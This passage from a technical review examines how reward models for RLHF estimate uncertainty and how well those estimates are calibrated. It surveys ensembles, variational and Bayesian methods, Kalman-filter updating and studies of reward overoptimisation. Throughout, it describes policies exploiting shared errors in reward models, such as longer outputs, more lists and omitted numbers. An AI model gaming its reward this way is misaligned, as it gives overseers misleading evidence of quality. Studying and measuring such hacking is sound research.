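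A correlation of 0.36 is weak, but even an exact posterior would give a correlation well below 1, because an uncertain estimate can be right by chance. If the true standard deviation typically varied by a factor of 1.5 between pairs, and errors were normally distributed, the correlation would be about a third. The failure to beat random choice is therefore more informative. Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. They suggested pretraining several models or using far larger ensembles.

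Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reached a more favourable result with the gold-model design. They trained five proxy reward models on the same data, which covered 46,000 prompts, using a different random seed for each. In one version, they first reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among raters. The main proxies had 44 million parameters and the gold model had 7 billion. In best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, ensembles improved the final gold score over single models by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

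With noisy labels, optimising the members' average reward still led to overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling. Using the lowest member's reward, or subtracting the variance between members from the average, prevented it. During PPO training with noisy labels, this variance grew about 2.5-fold when the policy maximised the average, but only by about 20% when it maximised the average minus the variance. Maximising the average had evidently moved the policy towards responses on which the members disagreed. Results improved noticeably when the ensemble grew from three members to four, but little when it grew from four to five.

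Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models from the same pretraining run shared many errors. When they used one of their largest reward models to select the best of 64 summaries, it rated the selected summaries 2.21 points above the average summary. The gain was 1.96 points when measured by models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network, and 1.68 when measured by models with different pretraining. An ensemble fine-tuned from one network therefore misses errors that would show up as disagreement between separately pretrained members.

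They then built ensembles of five and measured how often a larger reward model scored the selected summary above one from the original policy. Summaries selected by a single reward model won 85.3% of the time. Averaging the rewards of a separately fine-tuned ensemble raised this to 87.3%, and averaging those of a separately pretrained one raised it to 90.0%. Subtracting the standard deviation from the average gave 87.2% and 89.5%, so the gain came from averaging, not from penalising disagreement. This differs from the noisy-label result of Coste and colleagues, who optimised much harder and introduced random errors into the labels. Networks may memorise random errors differently, whereas raters' systematic habits affect every member similarly.

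Even separately pretrained members shared faults. Lists made up about 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data, but roughly 50% of answers after reinforcement learning against the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length, except those trained for factual accuracy, which became shorter and left out numbers. The members all gave higher scores to these changes, so the spread of their scores did not reveal the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that dropout and epistemic neural networks may fail in the same way, because neither method measures how far a response is from the training data.

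A simple model shows how shared errors mislead. Suppose each member's error has variance s² and any two members' errors have correlation ρ. The expected variance between members is (1 − ρ)s², while the variance of the error in their average is

ρs² + (1 − ρ)s²/K.

With five members, s = 1 and ρ = 0.8, the members' standard deviation is about 0.45, but their average is typically wrong by 0.92. Adding members removes only the independent part of the error. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a corresponding result for policies, which approach the optimal policy for the members' shared, biased reward as the ensemble grows.

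Zhai and colleagues tried to make the LoRA ensemble members differ from one another. They stacked the members' A matrices into one tall matrix, whose rank is low if the members are alike and high if they are independent. Because rank is hard to optimise directly, they trained for a large nuclear norm (the sum of the matrix's singular values) relative to the matrix's overall size.

With an ordinary LoRA ensemble, the uncertainty rose quickly as the policy began to change, and then hardly distinguished good responses from overoptimised ones. When the ensemble's members were forced to be diverse, the uncertainty rose steadily throughout. On Llama 2 7B, accuracy was 68.5% for one fully fine-tuned model, 71.0% for the ordinary LoRA ensemble and 72.0% for the diverse one. Overoptimisation still occurred when the policy maximised the diverse ensemble's average, but disappeared when the objective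 also subtracted the uncertainty.

The resulting spread is hard to interpret as a posterior. The training loss fits only the members' average reward to the comparisons, so individual members don't have to fit the data. Two members with reward gaps of 5 and −1 between the preferred and rejected options fit a comparison as well as two members with gaps of 2. The diversity term also acts on weights instead of rewards, and researchers choose its strength. The spread therefore doesn't show which reward functions the comparisons allow, though it may still be a useful warning signal.

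Later results for active learning are more encouraging than Gleave and Irving's, but they do not show which change made the difference. Asghari and colleagues also chose questions by the variance of preference probabilities, and with a simulated rater their method needed less than a tenth as many labels as standard training. They used an ensemble of 100 members with random priors, but they also updated the policy continually and chose from 120 possible pairs of fresh responses to each prompt, whereas Gleave and Irving chose from 16 existing comparisons.

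No best method has emerged. In *RewardUQ*, a Laplace approximation for a linear head scored highest in most settings, but an ensemble of small networks did better when both were trained on the UltraFeedback dataset. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method, and *RewardUQ* concludes that most earlier studies could have chosen a better starting model.

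## Variational inference and sequential updating

Variational inference approximates the posterior with the closest distribution from a family that is easy to handle, such as Gaussians. It fits the mean and spread by gradient descent, which replaces the intractable integral in Bayes' rule with an optimisation problem. By contrast, a Laplace approximation uses only the peak of the posterior and the curvature there, and the trained networks in an ensemble may not represent the posterior at all.

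### The evidence lower bound

Let q(θ) be a candidate distribution over the reward model's parameters. Its distance from the posterior is KL(q(θ) ‖ p(θ | D)), which nobody can compute directly because it contains the posterior. An identity gets round the problem:

log p(D) = L(q) + KL(q(θ) ‖ p(θ | D)), where L(q) = E_q[log p(D | θ)] − KL(q(θ) ‖ p(θ)).

Here p(D), the evidence, is the probability of the raters' choices averaged over the prior. It does not depend on q, so any increase in L(q) reduces the KL divergence between q and the posterior by the same amount. This divergence is never negative, so L(q) cannot exceed log p(D), which is why it is called the evidence lower bound (ELBO).

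The first term of L(q) is high when reward functions drawn from q make the observed choices probable. Maximizing this term alone would shrink q to the single best-fitting reward function. The second term penalizes q for departing from the prior, and the penalty becomes infinite as q shrinks to a point. Each new comparison contributes to the first term but not to the second, so the best q narrows as data accumulate.

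In the example where A beats B in all three comparisons and the reward gap has a Gaussian prior with variance 8/3, the best Gaussian is slightly closer to the exact posterior than the Laplace approximation is.

| | Mean gap | Variance | Predicted chance of a fourth win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace approximation | 1.48 | 1.21 | 0.77 |
| Gaussian with the highest ELBO | 1.66 | 1.27 | 0.79 |
| Exact posterior | 1.66 | 1.31 | 0.79 |

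For this Gaussian, the first term is −0.79 and the divergence from the prior is 0.62. The bound is therefore −1.41, and the exact value of log p(D) is −1.40.

The quality of the result depends on the family. Large models often use one that treats all parameters as independent, because it needs only one variance per parameter. For the earlier pair of responses, whose rewards each had a prior variance of 4, suppose comparisons have reduced the variance of the gap between the rewards to 0.1. Each reward still has a variance of about 2, nearly all of it shared. The best independent approximation gives each reward a variance of 0.1, which is far too small, and the gap a variance of 0.2, which is twice what it should be. When the posterior has several separate peaks, a Gaussian q usually fits only one of them, because the divergence heavily penalises probability placed between peaks.

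### A distribution for each response

Some models give every response its own hidden variables, and fitting a separate q to each response would be slow. Amortised inference trains one network to read a response and output the parameters of that response's q, so a new response needs only one pass through the network.

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, built a language-model reward model this way. It describes each response by 1,024 factors, none of which can be negative, and the reward is the inner product

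r(x, y) = θᵀΦ = Σ θ_k Φ_k,

where θ_k is the strength of factor k in the response and Φ_k is the weight of that factor for all responses. (In this model, θ stands for the factors and not for the network's parameters.) Both have Gamma priors, a standard choice for positive quantities. The approximate posteriors are Weibull distributions, also confined to positive values, because they are easy to sample: with u drawn uniformly between 0 and 1,

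θ_k = λ_k · (−log(1 − u))^(1/c_k).

Two small networks compute the scale λ_k and the shape c_k from the backbone's features. The sample is a smooth function of both, so ordinary backpropagation can train the whole system. On an 8-billion-parameter model, training took 11.86 hours instead of 11.70.

Duan and colleagues interpret the randomness in θ as aleatoric and the randomness in Φ as epistemic. The aleatoric label needs care. Their prior gives every response the same distribution over the factors θ, whatever its text, and the factors generate only the rater's choice. With Bayes' rule alone, a new response's factors would therefore stay at the prior until a rater compared it with another response. The network links the text to the factors, and its weights have no distribution. θ acts as a noisy bottleneck that limits how much of the text can influence the reward.

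The training objective multiplies the KL terms by a tuned weight of 10⁻⁵. The ELBO would give the factors' KL term a weight of 1, so the fitted distributions do not approximate the posterior under the stated prior.

### Results of the non-negative model

Trained on 40,000 examples from Unified-Feedback, a collection of preference data, with Gemma 2B as the backbone, the model chose the preferred response in 74.2% of held-out comparisons. An ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model scored 68.8%, and the average of three such models scored 69.9%. The advantage over the single Bradley-Terry model fell to 2.7 points with the newer Gemma 2 backbone. InfoRM, the competing method with the most similar design, also passes the text through a noisy bottleneck, and it scored 71.6% with Gemma 2B. With 400,000 examples, the new model led InfoRM by only 0.8 points on Gemma 2B.

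The model also depended less on length. On the hard part of the RM-Bench benchmark, where the worse response is deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.488 to 0.123. Accuracy on those pairs rose only from 33.6% to 36.3%. Random guessing would score 50%, so the model still usually prefers the longer, worse response.

For the policy experiments, the team fitted the new head to an 8-billion-parameter reward model that already performed well, and used it to train two policies with PPO. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after.

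| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B before | After | OpenRLHF Llama 3 8B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83.9 | 82.5 | 74.8 | 77.1 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 77.2 | 74.7 | 72.5 | 60.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 72.8 | 78.2 | 44.9 | 52.4 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 72.3 | 70.7 | 54.5 | 57.5 |
| RACE (reading comprehension) | 66.5 | 83.3 | 79.2 | 75.7 |
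| BBH (varied reasoning) | 64.5 | 67.7 | 61.2 | 55.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 70.1 | 70.7 | 61.0 | 64.6 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 32.6 | 72.0 | 48.5 | 54.3 |
| Mean | 67.5 | 75.0 | 62.1 | 62.3 |

The mean gains are 7.5 and 0.2 points. Duan and colleagues report gains of 12.2 and 6.6, but their averages for the untrained policies do not match the individual scores. Nearly all of the first policy's gain comes from RACE and TriviaQA. The TriviaQA gain probably comes from a change in how the policy formats answers, since PPO on general instructions is unlikely to have taught it so many facts. For the second policy, the original reward model without the new head gave a slightly higher mean of 62.8.

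Judgements of whole answers were more favourable. GPT-4.1 preferred the first trained policy on 50% of difficult prompts and its untrained version on 22%. Two human experts compared 50 pairs of answers and favoured the trained policy by 51% to 31%, a difference that could be due to chance in so small a sample. Neither comparison included a policy trained with an ordinary reward model, so the results do not isolate the effect of the new head.

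### Uncertainty or sparsity

Unlike an ordinary model, the non-negative model has few active factors, adds noise during training, and pulls the factors towards a prior. Duan and colleagues did not test these changes separately, and they also used learning rates five to ten times higher than the baseline's.

Uncertainty seems to have contributed little. No experiment penalised responses with uncertain rewards or tested whether uncertain rewards were more often wrong, so any benefit must have come through the average score. Weakening the prior tenfold, to a KL weight of 10⁻⁶, barely changed accuracy on RewardBench, which was 72.7%, compared with 72.5% at the chosen weight and 64.5% for the ordinary reward model. But the weaker prior did worse on average across the test sets.

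The ReLU function that produces each scale is a more likely source of the sparsity than the prior, because it sets all negative values to exactly zero. With the settings the team used, the Gamma prior is an exponential distribution with mean 1. This prior discourages inactive factors, because the KL penalty on a factor is zero when its distribution matches the prior and grows without limit as the factor shrinks to zero. For example, a factor with an exponential distribution of mean 0.01 has a penalty of 3.6 nats.

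A factor at zero also has no variance, so if the network fails to detect some quality in an unfamiliar response, the model treats that quality as absent with no uncertainty.

A drawback of non-negativity is that no factor can lower a reward. One highly weighted factor responded strongly to the refusal "Sorry, but I can't assist with that" when the question was about blowing up a balloon. GPT-5, which the team used to name the factors, described this factor as a sign of mishandled safety and low quality. With a strength of 0.97 and a weight of 0.030, the factor still added 0.029 to the reward. The model can rank such a refusal below a helpful answer only if other factors add more to the helpful answer's reward.

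### Inferring a standard from demonstrations

*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) uses amortised inference to adapt a reward model without retraining it. The user places example comparisons in the model's input, each with a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. The model then judges a new pair by the standard the examples imply.

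The uncertain quantity is z, the probability that the first response of the new pair wins. Its approximate posterior is a Beta distribution, which covers the values from 0 to 1. For each response, the model outputs a utility u and a confidence score s, and these determine the mean and concentration of the distribution:

μ = σ(u₁ − u₂), τ = softplus(s₁) + softplus(s₂) + 1.

The softplus function, log(1 + eˢ), keeps the concentration positive. The mean is the Bradley-Terry probability, and a higher τ makes the distribution narrower around it. The Beta family is conjugate to yes-or-no outcomes, so updating a Beta prior on one gives another Beta distribution. Both terms of the ELBO then have exact formulas, and training needs no random samples.

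Starting from a uniform prior, one observed win gives a Beta distribution with mean 2/3 and concentration 3. Hong and colleagues give the KL term a weight of λ/N, where N is the number of demonstrations, and prove that the loss for one comparison is then lowest at

τ = 2 + N/λ, μ = (1 + N/λ)/(2 + N/λ).

This is the exact posterior for N/λ identical wins. With λ = 0.1 and eight demonstrations, one label counts as 80, which gives a mean of 0.988 and a concentration of 82. If raters disagree about similar pairs, the best mean moves towards their average, but the best concentration stays at 2 + N/λ. A network could reach that concentration by counting the demonstrations, regardless of whether they are relevant to the new pair.

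On RM-Bench, a 4-billion-parameter version was 60.5% accurate with one demonstration and 70.8% with 64. A fixed Bradley-Terry reward model scored 70.2% without demonstrations, so the benefit is flexibility more than accuracy. When the demonstrations labeled harmful or dishonest answers as preferred, the model followed the reversed standard with up to 89% accuracy, which the fixed models could not do. Hong and colleagues note that this ability also makes misuse easier.

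They also reversed a share of the demonstrations and checked whether the model followed the reversed standard on the same share of new pairs. The average discrepancy fell from 0.099 with eight demonstrations to 0.076 with 64. This test measures how the model's choices respond to mixed examples, not whether its Beta distributions are correct. If 30% of demonstrations are reversed at random, an ideal predictor would give the usual winner about a 70% chance in every pair and so would always choose it, which the test would count as an error.

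Unlike the study of the non-negative model, this one tested the prior's contribution. With 32 demonstrations, the discrepancy on a safety dataset was 0.26 for a Bradley-Terry model trained with demonstrations and 0.25 for the Beta model without the KL term. Adding the KL term with a fixed weight reduced the discrepancy to 0.14, and using the weight of λ/N reduced it to 0.10. The improvement therefore came from the pull towards the prior, not from the Beta distribution alone.

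For reinforcement learning, the team multiplied each response's utility by its confidence. This means the ranking of responses with different confidences can depend on where the utility scale's zero is set, which is arbitrary. A policy trained on the weighted score solved 53.8% of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 51.4% for one trained with an ordinary reward model and 50.4% for one trained with an exact check of the answers. With λ = 0.5 instead of 0.1, training on the weighted score gave 50.2%.

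### Updating after each comparison

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, update a neural reward model's posterior one comparison at a time with a method called PreferenceEKF. It uses an extended Kalman filter, which engineers developed to track a moving object from noisy readings. Here the filter estimates the network's weights instead of an object's position, and it treats each label as a reading.

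The filter keeps a Gaussian with mean m and covariance Σ. Suppose the current mean gives response A a probability p of beating B, and let y be 1 if the rater chooses A and 0 otherwise. The update is

H = p(1 − p)(g_A − g_B)ᵀ, K = ΣHᵀ/(HΣHᵀ + V),

m ← m + K(y − p), Σ ← Σ − KHΣ,

where g_A and g_B are the gradients of the two rewards and V is the assumed variance of the noise in a label. The gain K determines how far a surprising label moves the mean. The filter uses each comparison once and does not need to store it. Because each update linearises the network around the current estimate, however, the order of the comparisons can affect the result, unlike in exact inference.

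The covariance of all the weights would be too large, so Zhou and Biyik restrict the filter to a subspace. They write the weights as

θ = Az + θ*,

where θ* is a trained starting point, A is a fixed matrix and z has only 200 entries. The filter tracks z alone. To find A, they train the network for 420 steps on eight labelled comparisons, keep 200 of the weight settings it passes through, and extract the main directions in which the weights moved. For a linear reward model, eight comparisons would supply at most eight useful directions. A neural network's gradients change during training, which adds directions, but eight comparisons are still a narrow basis. Random directions worked as well or better once the subspace was large enough.

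The noise variance V also affects the accuracy of the posterior. A yes-or-no label with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p = 0.5, but the team sets V to 0.07 for every comparison. Suppose A beats B once and the reward gap has the same Gaussian prior as before. The exact posterior has a mean of 0.90 and a variance of 1.85. One Kalman step with V = 0.25 gives a mean of 0.80 and a variance of 1.60. With V = 0.07, the mean is about 1.33 and the variance about 1.30, even after the team's five rounds of re-linearisation, so the filter updates too strongly on the label.

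The error reverses for one-sided contests. When a label contradicts a prediction of 0.99, the filter makes about a seventh of the correction implied by the Bradley-Terry likelihood. This limits the damage from mistaken labels but also makes a confident but wrong prediction hard to correct. Zhou and Biyik found that performance was sensitive to all of the filter's noise settings.

The main tests of PreferenceEKF used 12 simulated control tasks, such as walking robots, a hand twirling a pen and navigation through mazes. The reward models had two hidden layers of 64 units, or a few thousand weights, and learned from 60 comparisons after the initial eight. Simulated raters supplied the labels. PreferenceEKF predicted held-out comparisons better than ensembles, dropout and a Laplace approximation, and about as well as MCMC over the last layer. A PreferenceEKF run took 12 minutes, compared with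 355 for Laplace and 780 for MCMC, both of which reprocessed all earlier comparisons after every label.

Using PreferenceEKF's posterior to select the most informative comparisons was not significantly better than selecting comparisons at random, although informative selection helped the ensemble considerably. No method fitted the data well when the labels came from many human raters. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the raters' preferences had several peaks, which a single Gaussian cannot represent.

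They also tested the method on images, using a frozen pretrained backbone and a 500-dimensional subspace of the head, and it matched an ensemble on three tasks. They say it is unclear whether the method would work for reward models built on large language models. For a model with 8 billion weights and a 200-dimensional subspace, the matrix A alone would take 6.4 terabytes at 4 bytes per entry. For 10 million LoRA weights it would take 8 gigabytes, which is feasible, and they suggest LoRA for future work. The filter would also need new settings. It adds 0.0001 to the variance of each coordinate at every step, which has little effect over 60 comparisons. Over 50,000 comparisons, it would add 5 to the variance in any direction the data did not constrain, where the prior variance is only 0.07.

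### What each method leaves without uncertainty

| Method | What is random | What has no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Full MCMC, as in Izmailov and colleagues | All weights | Only the network's design |
| Zhou and Biyik | 200 coordinates of a subspace | Every change of weights outside the subspace |
| Laplace-LoRA | The added LoRA matrices | The pretrained weights |
| Laplace approximation for a linear head | The head's weights | The backbone's features |
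| Duan and colleagues | 1,024 factors per response and their 1,024 shared weights | The backbone and the networks that output the factors' distributions |
| Hong and colleagues | The preference probability for one pair | All weights |

In the first four rows, uncertainty about a response comes from reward functions that fit the same comparisons but score the response differently. This uncertainty can grow for an unfamiliar response if the random part of the model affects the response's score. In the last row, and for the factors in the row above it, a network with fixed weights outputs the spread directly. On unfamiliar text, that spread is as unreliable as the variances that Lou and colleagues' model predicted for multiplication problems.

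## Testing whether the uncertainty estimates are right

Suppose a reward model scores a response 3, with an interval from 2 to 4. Nobody can check directly whether the true reward lies in that interval, because raters only choose between responses. The probability of a choice is easier to test, but one answer is not enough. If the model puts the probability that A beats B between 0.6 and 0.9, a win for either response is consistent with that range. Estimating a probability of 0.7 with a standard error of 0.05 would take 84 independent answers about the same pair, and preference datasets usually contain only one. Tests therefore pool many pairs for which the model makes similar predictions.

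### Calibration of probabilities and bounds

The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins, such as 0.7 to 0.8, and compares the average prediction in each bin with what happened:

ECE = Σ (n_b/n) |f_b − p_b|.

Here n_b of the n predictions fall in bin b, p_b is their average predicted probability and f_b is the share that came true. If the predictions in a bin average 0.80 and the predicted winner wins 74 times out of 100, the bin's error is 0.06. *RewardUQ* counts each pair in both orders, because otherwise a dataset that always lists the preferred response first would contain only one kind of outcome.

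Chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated model an ECE of about 0.02 on 1,000 pairs spread evenly over ten bins. A low ECE also doesn't make a model useful, since always predicting 0.5 gives an ECE of zero when each pair is counted in both orders. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) makes the same point about constant predictions and relies more on the Brier score, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome. Always predicting 0.5 gives a Brier score of 0.25, while predicting 0.9 and being right 90% of the time gives 0.09.

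For intervals, *RewardUQ* introduces the expected bound calibration error,

EBCE = Σ (n_b/n) max(l_b − f_b, 0),

where the bins now group pairs by the lower bound on the preference probability, and l_b is the average lower bound in a bin. The error is positive when a response wins less often than its lower bound allows. Upper bounds need no separate test, since an upper bound on A's chance of winning is one minus the lower bound on B's.

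This measure is easy to satisfy. An interval from 0 to 1 for every pair has zero error. Misses can also cancel within a bin. For example, if the lower bound is 0.6 for all pairs, but the true probability is 0.4 for half of them and 0.9 for the rest, the average true probability is 0.65 and the error is zero, although half the intervals miss the true probability.

### Equal accuracy, different usefulness

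*RewardUQ* also sorts predictions by whether they are correct and whether they are confident. A prediction is confident if the reward intervals of the two responses do not overlap. The table shows three invented models, each tested on 1,000 pairs.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 480 | 400 | 900 |
| Confident and wrong | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| Unconfident and right | 320 | 400 | 0 |
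| Unconfident and wrong | 180 | 100 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Ranking score, α = 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Ranking score, α = 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Ranking score, α = 1 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

Models A and B are equally accurate, and each is confident about 500 of 1,000 pairs. Suppose a developer sends the other 500 to people, who correct every mistake. This leaves 20 errors with A and 100 with B. B is right 80% of the time whether or not it is confident, so its confidence gives no information about which of its predictions are correct.

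The ranking score combines the counts into one number,

CT/(T + αF) − CF/(F + αT),

where CT and CF are the numbers of confident right and confident wrong predictions, and T and F are all the right and wrong ones. At α = 0, the score compares how often the model is confident when right with how often it is confident when wrong, and ignores accuracy. At α = 1, it is the difference between the two confident counts as a share of all pairs, which favours accurate models. *RewardUQ* uses α = 0.2 as a compromise. With that choice, Model C outranks Model A even though C is confident about everything and its intervals can't help anyone find its errors. A higher ranking score can therefore come from a more accurate reward model instead of better uncertainty estimates.

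### The RewardUQ comparison

The *RewardUQ* team, at ETH Zurich, compared four methods under one procedure:

- an ensemble of 20 small heads
- an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters
- dropout with 20 random masks, applied to an implicit reward
- a Bayesian linear head, which uses a Laplace approximation.

The backbones were general-purpose Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion, already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. The team trained each method on three datasets: UltraFeedback (about 62,000 comparisons), Skywork (77,000) and Tulu 3 (273,000).

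The settings were chosen on UltraFeedback, using about 1,000 validation pairs. Settings with an ECE above 0.05 or an EBCE above 0.01 were discarded, and the one with the best ranking score was kept from the rest. The final test used RewardBench, with results averaged over its four categories: chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

The Bayesian linear head performed best in most settings, though not on UltraFeedback. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method, especially for the two methods with fixed features.

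Larger models scored better, but with diminishing returns, which the team attributes to overconfidence in larger models. As size increased, the rate of confident correct predictions rose faster than the rate of confident wrong predictions fell. Most of the smallest models' predictions were close to 0.5, and those further from 0.5 were slightly overconfident.

The methods differed little in calibration. ECE was typically below 0.10 and EBCE below 0.04. The main exception was the ensemble of small heads on the general-purpose 32-billion-parameter backbone, which had a much higher EBCE.

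The starting model matters partly because of the data it was trained on. The Skywork backbones had already been trained on about 400 times as many preference pairs as UltraFeedback contains. This made their features more suitable for the task, but a Bayesian head trained on UltraFeedback counts only the 62,000 new comparisons as evidence.

The methods also defined confidence differently. The intervals extended two standard deviations either side of the score for the small heads and dropout, but half a standard deviation for the Bayesian linear head. If the errors were normal and the standard deviations correct, those intervals would contain the true reward 95% and 38% of the time, respectively. The number of standard deviations affects how many predictions count as confident, so the ranking reflects this choice as well as how each method estimates uncertainty.

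The team did not train a policy with any of these reward models, arguing that the results would then have depended on the peculiarities of reinforcement learning as well as the quality of the uncertainty estimates. The comparison therefore shows how the methods perform on a fixed benchmark, but not which would remain reliable once a policy starts to optimise the reward.

### Testing epistemic uncertainty separately

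Checking calibration against single labels mostly tests total uncertainty, and rater randomness can make up most of that total. Gleave and Irving found that this randomness varied widely between pairs of summaries and was often large enough to obscure the epistemic uncertainty. This helps explain how their ensemble could be well calibrated even though disagreement among its members was only weakly related to its errors.

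A better test scores predictions of several labels together, as *The Neural Testbed* does. In the earlier example, reward gaps of −2, 0 and 2 occur in equal numbers. Suppose that neither of two models can distinguish the pairs. A point-estimate model sets every gap to zero, and a Bayesian model gives each of the three values equal probability. Both predict 0.5 for every label, so both are perfectly calibrated, with an average log loss of 0.69. If two raters judge each pair, the point-estimate model gives each of the four possible outcomes a probability of 0.25. The Bayesian model gives 0.35 to each of the two outcomes in which the raters agree and 0.15 to each of the others. Its average log loss for the two labels together is 1.31, compared with 1.39 for the point-estimate model.

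Dwaracherla and colleagues ran a test of this kind with simulated raters. After 40,000 comparisons, an ordinary reward model and an ensemble of ten small heads had similar losses on single labels, but the ensemble was much better at predicting several labels jointly. They describe the result as a sanity check. The ordinary model is easy to beat on joint predictions because it treats labels as independent and cannot represent uncertainty about the reward.

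### Why calibration can fail under optimisation

Optimizing against a reward model selects responses with high scores, which are more likely than average scores to be overestimates. Suppose true rewards and the reward model's errors are independent, each normally distributed with variance 1. The interval of the score plus or minus 1.96 then contains the true reward for 95% of responses. With the same reward model and policy, it contains the true reward for only 66% of responses chosen by best-of-64 sampling, and 33% of those chosen by best-of-1,000. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* proves that, apart from a constant offset, the average overestimate of the response chosen from n samples is at most √(2v log n) when the errors have variance v and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. This bound grows slowly and without limit as n increases.

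An exact posterior with the right prior would not have this problem. In the example, the true reward of a response with score s has mean s/2 and variance 1/2, however the response was chosen. A 95% interval based on that posterior therefore still contains the true reward 95% of the time after best-of-n selection. If intervals fail after selection, the likely cause is a wrong prior, a wrong model of the data or a poor approximation. Held-out tests can easily miss these faults because they contain few high-scoring responses. If 1,000 validation pairs came from the starting policy, only about two of their 2,000 responses would rank in the top 0.1% for their prompts, the range from which best-of-1,000 usually selects.

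Reinforcement learning also moves the policy away from the training data, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that a reward model that predicts well on the training distribution may not predict well on the optimised policy's responses. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) repeatedly retrains the reward model, giving more weight to training responses that the current policy is likely to generate. The same weights could adjust a calibration test, but only while the policy stays close to its starting point. At a KL divergence of 10 nats, a typical response from the new policy is about 22,000 times as probable under that policy as under the old one, so a few thousand held-out responses would include almost none like it. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) calibrates its reward intervals once, before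 policy training, so it relies on them staying accurate as the policy changes.

### Tracking errors during optimisation

A direct test measures the reward model's error and its stated uncertainty at intervals during policy training. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) did this in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, using a 13-billion-parameter gold model and a 7-billion-parameter proxy. Every ten PPO steps, they recorded the gold score, the proxy score and an error bar computed from the proxy's last-layer features. The error bar generally rose as the gap between the proxy and gold scores widened. The disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models was less informative. On a summarisation dataset, it did not rise steadily with the gap, and using five models did not help.

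Both the gap and the error bar grew over training, which may explain part of their relationship. Anything that increases steadily, such as the policy's distance from its starting point, could show a similar relationship with the gap. A stricter test would check whether the responses with the widest error bars at a single training step also have the largest errors.

Results also depend on which responses the test includes. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) compared gold scores with the disagreement between two reward models trained from different seeds. The correlation was −0.05 on ordinary samples from the starting policy and −0.70 on responses from a policy trained to seek out disagreement, although one of the reward models gave both sets similar scores. Large disagreement identified bad responses, but a held-out test on ordinary text would have missed this because disagreement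 was useless for ranking ordinary responses.

Where answers are objectively right or wrong, researchers can check calibration without a gold model. Agnihotri and Kapoor tested a judge that estimates the probability that a mathematical answer is correct, built by their own company, FuturixAI. They calibrated it on 1,024 answers from other models, froze it and used it to train a 1.7-billion-parameter policy for 100 steps. They graded all 25,600 answers that the policy produced against an answer key hidden from the judge. The judge's ECE on these answers was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a second judge that used the same backbone but took its probabilities from ordinary next-word predictions. The first judge's average estimate stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout, so optimisation did not make it overconfident.

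The judge overestimated accuracy on harder problems. When the policy trained only on problems that it had mostly failed before, the judge's average estimate was 0.28, but the true accuracy was 0.17. The calibration data had covered a mixture of difficulties, and the adjustment did not carry over to this harder set.

Better calibration did not clearly produce a better policy either. After training on the full problem set, the policy trained with FuturixAI's judge solved 76.8% of test problems and the policy trained with the other judge solved 75.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. The training method compares each answer's reward with the average for the same problem, so an error that shifts all the rewards for a problem equally has no effect. The experiment also ran for only 100 steps, so it provides little evidence about heavy optimisation.

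*Know What You Don't Know* (2025) found a similar dependence on the policy in process reward models, which estimate the chance that a partial solution will lead to a correct answer. Without recalibration, these models consistently overestimated that chance, and more so for weaker policies. The same partial solution is less likely to succeed if a weaker policy finishes it, so one set of estimates cannot be calibrated for every policy.

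Researchers could test whether the error bars on preference rewards remain the right size by checking them at each stage of training. For pairs of responses to the same prompt, they would divide the squared error in the predicted reward gap by the variance predicted for that gap. The average should stay near 1. If it rises to 16, the error bars are four times too narrow. The test works only if the proxy was trained on gold labels drawn at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities. If the gold model always labels the response it scores higher as better, as in Gao and colleagues' design, the proxy's scale has no fixed relation to the gold scale.

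Results from reinforcement learning and best-of-n are easier to compare at equal proxy scores than at equal KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs a larger KL divergence for the same amount of optimisation, but that the relation between proxy and gold scores is similar for both methods.

A small number of fresh human comparisons can detect gross overconfidence. If the reward model predicts that the new policy's responses will beat the old policy's 90% of the time, and the true rate is 70%, about 50 comparisons would usually reveal the difference.

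### Errors in the gold model

Disagreement within an ensemble does not reveal errors that all its members share, and *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* proves that no other use of the members' scores can reveal them either. If a response's true quality is raised by any amount and every member's error is lowered by the same amount, all the scores stay the same. Detecting a shared error therefore requires outside evidence, such as a gold model, which has errors of its own.

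Noise in the gold model looks like an error shared by every member of the ensemble. Suppose the ensemble's average has an error variance of 0.25, which the ensemble estimates correctly, and the gold model has independent noise with the same variance. The measured error variance is then 0.5, so the ensemble wrongly appears overconfident. Two gold models with independent errors would solve this. Measuring the ensemble's error against each of them and averaging the product of the two measurements cancels the noise.

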